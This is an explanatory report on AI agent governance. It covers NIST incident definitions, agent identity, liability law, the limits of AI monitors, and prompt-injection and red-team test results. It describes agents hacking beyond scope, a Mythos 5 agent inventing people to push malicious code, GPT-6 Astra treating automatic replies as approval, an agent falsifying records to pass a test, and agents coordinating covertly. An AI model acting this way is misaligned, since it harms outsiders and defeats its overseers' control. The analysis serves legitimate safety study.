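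The word "implicit" matters for two of Anthropic's examples. Nobody had forbidden the agent to send messages through calendar invitations, but the operator had implied that it should not send messages by withholding email access. Barring the agent from the personnel system likewise implied that it should not look up salaries. If these actions were significant enough, both would be control incidents. The deleted emails are harder to classify. The agent did the job it was given but misread the user's sentence, or perhaps took it too literally, since his words fit what the agent did at least as well as what he wanted. Whether the deletion was "uninstructed" depends on whether an instruction is what the user said or what he meant.

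Because the definition relies on implicit limits, an operator can decide after something goes wrong that the agent broke a rule the operator never stated. "Significant" is also undefined, and the agencies leave a common severity score to future work. Two companies could therefore see the same behaviour and report different numbers of control incidents. Anthropic had anticipated this kind of problem. It told NIST that whether an action counts as a failure often depends on context, intent and consequences that no definition can fix in advance, and it asked for a shared vocabulary instead of a bright-line test. The October definition is useful as a shared vocabulary, but it would be a poor basis for ranking companies by their incident counts.

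A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose the seed shop's agent tries to change seven dates so that the duplicate report will show zero, and the database blocks the change because its account lacks permission to edit dates. No record has changed, but the owner has learned that her agent will falsify records to pass a test and that one permission setting stopped it.

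An operator learns about a near-miss only if somebody looks for it. A refused command, for example, leaves a line in a log, but no customer complains about it. An operator who organises a response only after harm appears will therefore collect no near-misses. This is a modest reason to have some arrangements in place beforehand, regardless of how often serious incidents occur.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate in an SI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to, its operator has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents, such as an agent moving machinery or making payments without authority, have no target in the computer-security sense.

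The agencies quote the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident in full, and it is wider than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic stressed the part about jeopardising information "without lawful authority", but the definition also covers violations of security procedures and acceptable use policies. A company that had banned messages in calendar invitations could therefore have treated Anthropic's second example as a cybersecurity incident. Few companies will think of such a rule before an agent sends messages this way, so the new category is still useful.

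### What counts as "uninstructed"

National Law Review calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier because it shifts the focus to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The agencies define an action as uninstructed when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, they count actions resulting from a hostile prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so they do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

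This leaves only one of the three risks in the January request, the risk from an uncompromised model. It also excludes the criminal's agent, which does what its operator tells it to do.

The October definition can produce strange results, because it can classify deletions differently depending on who wrote the text that prompted them and why, even when the text and the loss of orders are the same. In ordinary speech, a stranger who slips a note into a delivery box has not instructed the shop's staff, but the definition treats the rival's paragraph as an instruction and the resulting deletion as an instructed action. Now suppose the agent clears the order table because an old manual from the shop's software supplier advises doing so before an update. The manual's author was neither the operator nor an adversary, so this deletion is uninstructed and may be a control incident.

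In TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot. He also objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories. The organisations he lists as victims of recent incidents were not training or evaluating an agent when one reached them. He argues that for them an unwelcome agent is an intrusion, and they should report it as one. The drafting process may have contributed to the emphasis on laboratories. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies took feedback from a NIST consortium's task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment.

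A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the cause of an incident at the start. If the seed shop's owner finds on Monday that last week's orders are gone, her database records will look the same whether the agent followed a hostile note or made its own mistake. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at the May workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a prompt injection.

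Memory makes the problem worse. Anthropic describes agents that save a false statement from a document and act on it long after the document has gone. An attacker may have planted the statement, or the agent may have inferred something wrongly and stored it as fact. Either way, the agent's behaviour looks like normal reasoning from notes it already treats as reliable. Only the agent's own mistake could be a control incident under the October definition, and the owner may never find out whether the agent or an attacker was the source.

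She should not wait to find out. On Monday morning she needs to stop the agent, revoke its credential, save the logs and restore the orders, whoever was at fault. If her emergency plan applied only to control incidents, she would have to finish the investigation before she could respond. A better plan would start when an agent exceeds its limits and leave the classification until later. The agencies' phrase "primary cause" seems to allow for this, since people normally establish a primary cause at the end of an inquiry. Official guidance still covers prompt injections, because they remain cybersecurity incidents under NIST's general guide.

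This difficulty is a reason not to rely on the definition to detect incidents, but the definition can still be used afterwards, when the cause starts to matter. If the rival's note caused the deletion, the owner should remove the note, and other shops that sell to the rival should check their delivery boxes. If the agent gamed its test without outside prompting, the fault may lie in the model. Other businesses that use the same model could then see the same behaviour even without an attacker, so the model's developer needs to know quickly.

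Counting injections and uninstructed actions separately is also more informative. Suppose a developer combines them and reports 40 incidents one year and 80 the next. The rise might mean that its models behave worse, or only that attackers have become more active, and these problems call for quite different remedies. The counts are therefore worth keeping separate, provided that a responder may write "cause unknown" for as long as that is true.

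### An identity for each agent

Classifying an incident is easier when the records show which agent acted and for whom. NIST had been working on how to establish this since February, alongside its work on incidents. On 17 February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose stated aim is for businesses and the public to adopt agents with confidence. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST warned that without reliable agents that can work with one another, the market might fragment and adoption stall.

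The initiative has three parts. NIST helps industry develop standards and represents American interests in international standards bodies. It works with the National Science Foundation to support open protocols that let agents communicate. It also researches security and identity, including, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), ways for agents to prove who they are to people and to other agents. The initiative does more to promote the technology than to contain it, though the two aims overlap where customers refuse to buy what they cannot trust.

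The identity work began with NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, NIST asked, among other questions, how AI agents differ from other software agents, which the January definition might seem to have settled. The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, many with dozens of pages attached. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said at a conference that standards are normally much more mature when his colleagues start this kind of project. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards for agents than creating new ones.

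Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's August warnings about bad habits it had found, including shared credentials, access tokens that never change, and overly broad permissions. NIST also warned against asking people for too many approvals, because constant requests wear them out. When people approve requests without reading them, the log is misleading because it still records that they agreed.

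On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for enterprise and consumer agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles all treat each agent as an accountable identity. An agent should not share the identity of the people or systems it serves, and an investigator should be able to trace it back to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should step in when the risks are higher. Its permissions should be separate from its own decisions about what to try. Its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter.

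These principles address what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who has none. The seed shop's agent is a confused deputy when it obeys the rival's paragraph. Biometric Update explains that preventing this takes a combination of clear delegation, least privilege, separate policies and access decisions that follow fixed rules. The shop's database would check whether this agent, working for this owner on this task, may delete orders that are not duplicates, and would block the deletion however persuasive the paragraph was.

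An accountable identity would also help the owner on Monday morning. If her agent and her nightly script both log in with the shop's general password, she cannot tell which of them deleted the orders. With separate identities she can, and she can cut off one without stopping the other. To learn whether the agent acted on the rival's note, she would also need the record of what the agent read, because an identity shows only who issued a command.

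NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not satisfy every principle. It plans to demonstrate working examples with commercial products before it publishes a full practice guide. For now, operators who want agents to have separate identities have to build those identities from standards written for people and ordinary software.

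## What becomes hard to govern when software acts

If each program has its own identity, the seed shop's owner can find out which one deleted her orders. She still won't know whether she had authorised the deletion, whether anyone could have stopped it in time, or who should compensate the seven customers. Lawyers and economists worked on such questions long before software could act, because people have always relied on others to act for them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that AI agents raise much the same problems, but that the solutions developed for people carry over rather badly.

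### How far a user's authority goes

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent would face the same gaps, and American agency law has rules for them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the most authoritative summary of that law, an agent must interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal (the person the agent acts for) wants, and must sometimes ask the principal. The agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so it may not exploit gaps in its instructions for its own benefit or somebody else's.

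Kolt wants designers and regulators to give AI agents something like this duty, because it spares users from listing every exception. He also suggests training agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, since such agents are more likely to ask. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill, the AI Agent Act, would similarly require agents with access to a user's email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like" way, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

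A duty of loyalty does little to constrain software, however. A human agent who betrays a client can lose pay, a licence or a reputation, but an AI agent doesn't by default value any of these. If developers trained it to care about its own money, they would create the conflict of interest that the duty exists to prevent. Many agents also fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, as did the agent that deleted one order from each of 38 pairs.

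Kolt raises these objections himself, and uses agency law as a guide for designers and legislators instead of applying it directly to software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise uses the law to specify harms to avoid. This is a sensible use of agency law, but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* objects that the approach relies on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

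An AI agent may also pass its work to other agents. Human agents can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create other agents to help with a task. If the seed shop's agent did this and handed over its database credential, the owner would be relying on a program she had not chosen.

Even clear permission from the user may not satisfy the company whose system the agent enters. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on 9 March 2026 a district judge barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains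 that she thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if users had given theirs.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated her order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win because the person who "accesses" Amazon's computers is the user. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). By "tool" they meant an instrument of the user, though the Assistant is an agent in the sense used here. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

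The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. A customer who sends an agent to a site that forbids agents may therefore be taking a legal risk herself. The facts also favoured Perplexity. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. If an agent chose to enter a site that no user had mentioned, it would be harder to argue that the user was the one gaining access.

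Contract law is more settled. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. If the seed shop's agent orders a pallet of compost, the shop is probably bound by the order. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a certain kind of task may give it implied authority to continue, and that one who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may ratify it. If the shop's owner uses the compost while disputing the bill, she may therefore ratify an order she never authorised.

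### Oversight at machine speed

Rules about an agent's authority help only if somebody notices when the agent exceeds it. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that people often can't supervise agents in detail because the agents do too much too quickly. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter said companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Kolt calls this approach promising but potentially perilous. In the usual arrangement, the monitor checks every action and passes the suspicious ones to a person.

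An illustrative calculation shows what that person would face. Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it sorts them like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

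The monitor reduces the number of actions the reviewer has to check from 10,000 to about 109, and misses only half a harmful action on average. But only about 9% of the flagged actions are harmful (9.5 out of 109.4), because harmless actions are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones.

This makes the review tedious and hard to check. If the agents take their 10,000 actions in an hour, one reviewer has 33 seconds for each flag. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 91% of the time, but every harmful action will go ahead. If a more careful reviewer recognises 70% of the flagged harmful actions, the monitor and reviewer together stop between six and seven of the original 10, although the monitor flagged nearly all of them.

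A monitor that caught every harmful action would hardly change the reviewer's job, since 91% of the flags would still be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, because about half the flags would then be real, but a monitor that raises fewer false alarms will often miss more harmful actions. Safer agents make a larger share of the flags false. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful and the false alarm rate is 1%, fewer than 1% of the flags are real, and a reviewer may check a hundred without finding anything wrong.

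The more serious objection is that the monitor may fail in the same way as the agent. Kolt notes that monitoring agents face the same risks as other agents, and that their failures could do more damage if people have come to trust them. The calculation assumes the monitor will catch 95% of problems, whatever their cause. But if a rival's paragraph in a delivery note can mislead the seed shop's agent, it may also mislead a monitor built on a similar model. An operator who has tested the monitor only on ordinary mistakes doesn't know what share of attacks it will catch.

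### Actions that nobody can take back

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. Kolt quotes the passage as an early statement of the problem of giving machines the right goals. But speed and irrevocability are separate problems, and a fast mistake may not matter much if someone can reverse it.

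Operators can therefore reserve human approval for actions they could not undo. If 20 of the 109 flags concern such actions, the reviewer can spend three minutes on each instead of 33 seconds, and leave the others for later. Operators can also make more actions reversible. The seed shop's agent could mark duplicate orders as cancelled and delete them a month later, which would give the seven customers time to complain.

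It is often hard to tell in advance whether an action can be reversed, because that depends on what other people do next. The owner can restore the order table from last night's backup, but she loses this morning's orders unless she has recorded them elsewhere. If she has already posted half of what a customer paid for, correcting the database won't get the remaining seeds to him before the planting season ends. A refund reverses a payment only if the seller, the bank or a court agrees. An agent whose credential gives access to the backups may delete those too.

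An operator can cancel an agent's booking the next morning, but cannot undo its disclosure of personal information. A May 2026 discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives the example of an assistant told to book a class at midnight. According to the Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the server that holds the user's data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning record shows that it would normally have asked the user first, but it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

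The example also shows why the agent should not decide for itself when it needs approval. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the action as serious, but it went ahead anyway. A rule enforced outside the model could have blocked the intrusion, though that would have meant a missed class.

### Who answers for the harm

Several parties might have prevented the Singapore leak. One company built the model, another built the agent around it, others supplied the software tools and the hosting, and the user gave the instruction. Lawyers call this the problem of "many hands". *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that agents make it worse because their independence shifts. Tort law on AI relies on how far the user controlled the output and the developer could foresee its uses and harms, and shifting independence weakens both that control and that foresight.

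A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so applying agency law naively could let an operator escape liability by supervising less. Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He also draws on the rule that a principal is liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent, which could apply to developers as well as operators.

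Courts and legislators have so far mostly rejected the excuse that nobody was responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. Mondaq's *AI Negligence* reports that when Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, the British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission." The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The chatbot only gave advice, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a company is liable when its software takes an action the company never expected.

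California has gone further by statute. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and according to AGORA's summary they may also point to the fault of others. The statute therefore leaves open how liability is divided among the people and companies involved.

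*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing the blame according to how the person and the agent worked together. If the agent was only an instrument, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply. If the two planned the task together, courts would borrow from the law on contractors and professional malpractice. If the agent drifted from the task on its own, courts would use strict product liability and the rules on an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job for which the employer is not normally liable. The main evidence would be the interaction log, which shows where the agent left the authorised task.

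This is a useful way to read a log, but the frolic comparison could restore some of the excuse that California took away from operators. Dickinson Wright argues that the comparison fails under existing law because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and only an agent can go on a frolic.

If courts expect more care from specialised agents, as Kolt proposes, well-resourced developers may avoid building them and leave the work to smaller firms that build less safely. Companies can also shift liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term does not bind an outsider whose server the agent damages, but it may determine which company ultimately pays.

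Hacking laws also raise the problem of intent. The CFAA generally requires intentional conduct, and The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that, according to law firms, no court has considered how to determine intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to infer intent from the agent's conduct and attribute it to a person or company. Courts already do something similar for corporations, which also have no minds. Under the proposal, relevant factors include how far the agent departed from its instructions and whether it persisted despite obstacles.

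Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would change the test. It would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The bill had not become law by November 2026, when Dickinson Wright found no federal statute on agents' liability. The firm also found two pending suits against OpenAI. One of them, by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, relies on California's computer-access law. Perplexity's defence may not help OpenAI much in that suit, because no customer had directed OpenAI's agents to the sites they entered.

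Other jurisdictions do not yet offer a model to follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and that no one has yet interpreted "goods" in India's product-liability law to include software. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents. Existing cases make it fairly predictable that some company will be held responsible for an agent's actions, but it is much harder to predict which company.

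### What outsiders can see

Someone affected by an agent's actions usually has to identify the agent before they can complain to anyone. The agent's operator may have a full log, but the owner of a server it contacts sees only a series of requests from an unfamiliar address. Kolt describes agents as black boxes, both because researchers understand little of how the underlying models work and because outsiders know little about how the leading companies build and test them.

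Chan and colleagues propose three remedies in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). Agent identifiers would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Real-time monitoring would follow the agent's activity, and activity logs would keep a record of it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the identifier would name one running instance of an agent and might carry other information, such as safety certifications. Existing identifiers are less reliable for this purpose. An internet address may not pick out a single agent, and OAuth, a common type of login token, cannot connect an agent's dealings with different companies or link a subagent to the agent that created it.

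Suppose an agent sends a wholesaler 300 contradictory orders for beans in ten minutes. If the orders carry an identifier for the agent, the wholesaler can block it, find its operator and keep serving everyone else. NIST's identity principles of October 2026 have a similar aim.

*Visibility into AI Agents* also discusses how such records could harm privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that leaked records could help attackers choose valuable targets. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests a commercial risk for developers as well. Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. Perplexity answered, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising. Both complaints may be fair. A website could use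 the same identifier to block a dangerous agent or a rival's, so developers have a reason to leave it out unless the law limits how websites may use it. Warner's draft bill tries to address both concerns by combining a registry of trusted agents with rights of access to large platforms.

Identifiers also work least well for the agents it is most important to identify. A criminal will remove or forge an agent's identifier, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may reach other systems through an account without one. A website could refuse all unidentified agents, but it would first have to distinguish them from people.

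### Many agents at once

Agents can cause harm together even when each one is identifiable and stays within its limits. Suppose the seed shop and its rival both let agents set the price of tomato seeds. Each agent learns that the other matches any price cut within a minute, so cutting prices never wins customers. Both keep their prices high and gardeners pay more, although neither owner asked for this and the agents exchanged no messages. Kolt mentions collusion between competing vendors' agents as one such risk. Competition law is poorly prepared for this kind of pricing because it mostly depends on finding an agreement.

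Failures can also spread or coincide. Kolt warns that one agent's failure may quickly affect others that rely on it. Even agents that never interact may fail together if they use the same model. Imagine 100 shops whose agents each have a 1% chance of wrongly deleting orders on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one shop a day loses orders. If a shared flaw causes all the failures, no shop loses orders on about 99 days in 100, and all 100 shops lose them on the remaining day. Each agent's failure rate is 1% in both cases, so testing one agent alone would not show which pattern to expect.

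Agents may also coordinate directly. According to an account reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, OpenAI's agents used a software package manager as a message board during a training run between May and July 2026. Other agents may keep running after their owners forget them. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, quoted by Kolt, compares these to space junk, which can set off a chain reaction of collisions.

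Kolt's remedy is to design agents that serve more than their user's interests, but this conflicts with the duty of loyalty. A shop owner who finds that her pricing agent has been charging less to benefit gardeners in general will probably replace it with one that doesn't. It is also unclear who should decide which interests count, and Kolt leaves that question open.

Limits may be more practical to impose in the places where agents meet. A marketplace operator can see all its sellers' prices and could, for example, restrict how often an agent may change them, without requiring any agent to act against its owner. But the operator would then have considerable power over other people's businesses, and some operators, including Amazon, also sell their own goods.

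## Controlled tests of agents that exceed their task

The seed shop's agents misbehave because the examples were written to show misbehavior. To learn when real agents misbehave, testers give an agent a task and repeat it many times under the same conditions. Some testers plant hostile instructions for the agent to read. Others give the agent a very hard task without attacking it. Under NIST's October definition, an agent causes a control incident only if it strays from its task without an attacker's involvement.

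### When somebody attacks the agent

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, described an early set of attack tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). CAISI uses "hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The testers used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. In each trial, the agent had a legitimate task and came across material containing an attacker's instructions. The hijacking succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models that had been tested with AgentDojo.

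The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three environments they weren't written for. Since the model hadn't changed, the 11% had mostly measured its resistance to existing attacks.

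Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. CAISI chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. The seed shop's rival could make that many attempts by buying 25 packets of seeds. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks almost every time and given in to others easily. File theft seldom worked, for example, while running a malicious script often did. An operator needs to know which attacks work, and the average doesn't show this.

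The 81% figure is nearly two years old and should not be quoted as a current rate. About a year after those tests, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but with so many attempts, that is weak evidence of how likely any single attempt is to work. The models differed sharply in how hard they were to hijack, and the more capable ones were not always harder. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold.

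More recently, OpenAI has described its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was comparing two of its own products, and the comparison can't be converted into a score on CAISI's test. Some agents have probably become harder to hijack by late 2026, but none of these results gives a percentage comparable to the 81%, and any such percentage would hold only until someone wrote a better attack.

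### 122 runs with the internet on

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The tests were meant to measure the models' skill, not whether they would stay within their task. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those tested, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet.

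AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download software, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs with seven models. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 14%. The split by model comes from AISI's counts, and the intervals assume that the runs were independent.

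| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% | 19 |

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI itself had provided the connection, so the agents had not escaped their sandbox.

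The runs were not fully independent. One agent posted public offers to collaborate on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run in the table involved an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent. The ten runs therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, and the uncertainty is wider than the interval indicates.

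These messages also make it harder to separate failures that involve an attacker from failures that don't. An agent that acts on a note from another agent is in much the same position as the seed shop's agent reading the rival's paragraph, except that no person wrote the note. It is unclear whether another agent working on the same task would count as an adversarial source under NIST's definition.

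AISI offers several explanations. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

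He is right that the set-up made the attacks possible, but it doesn't fully explain them. AISI found no out-of-bounds actions in 112 runs under the same basic conditions, and some of the agents that did go out of bounds had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. However, the difference between models would mean less if most of the faulty prompts were in Mythos 5's runs.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

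### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI then built a test to measure this kind of behaviour without endangering anybody. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which other language models play everything the agent deals with, including the network and the people. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. The agent faced a difficult security challenge, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in most scenarios a summary of earlier work told the agent that everything so far had failed. The classifiers were off again because AISI wanted to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes, as the institute explains in its post about the results, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*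 (2026).

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to attack an outside project's supply chain in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Souly and colleagues, who ran the tests, counted any run in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code, even if the simulated maintainer rejected it. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its zero is less certain than the other two figures.

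The 29.2% figure could be too high or too low even for this kind of task. Some runs used up their turns while the agent was still stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. But the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations tend to bring out the behaviour, which may have raised the rate.

The testers reran the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials, and it attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it attacked in 4 of 49 (8%). (July's rate was also 8%, but only by coincidence, since the tasks and models were different.) Much of the behaviour thus depended on a gap in the wording that an operator could close with one sentence. A limit outside the model is still needed because Astra attacked in four runs despite the added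 sentence.

In those ten scenarios, Astra also requested approval for a specific action in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody was there to answer, so the scaffolding sent its standard reply, which told the agent to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

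Asking before acting makes an agent safer only if a person answers. Testing software often sends an automatic reply, as AISI's did, to keep a run going. An operator who leaves a similar reply in place overnight approves every request the agent makes. The scaffolding could instead refuse requests or hold them until morning.

### A better-behaved model, or a worse one

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. In these tests, which used realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls.

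Both results may be correct. OpenAI's tests resemble everyday work, whereas AISI gave the model a hacking challenge it had already failed several times. A model can improve on the first kind of test and get worse on the second, perhaps because a more capable model finds more ways around an obstacle. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a buyer choosing an agent to handle invoices, and AISI's is more relevant to a security firm.

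OpenAI also has a commercial interest in favourable results, although its internal tests do not always produce them. It dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

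### Skill without a temptation to stray

AISI published its newest test on 1 December. In Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network, agents had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers, and no one had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

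The agents did what AISI asked of them, so this test does not show whether they would exceed a task, but it does show how much damage an agent might do if it did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The simulated company had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

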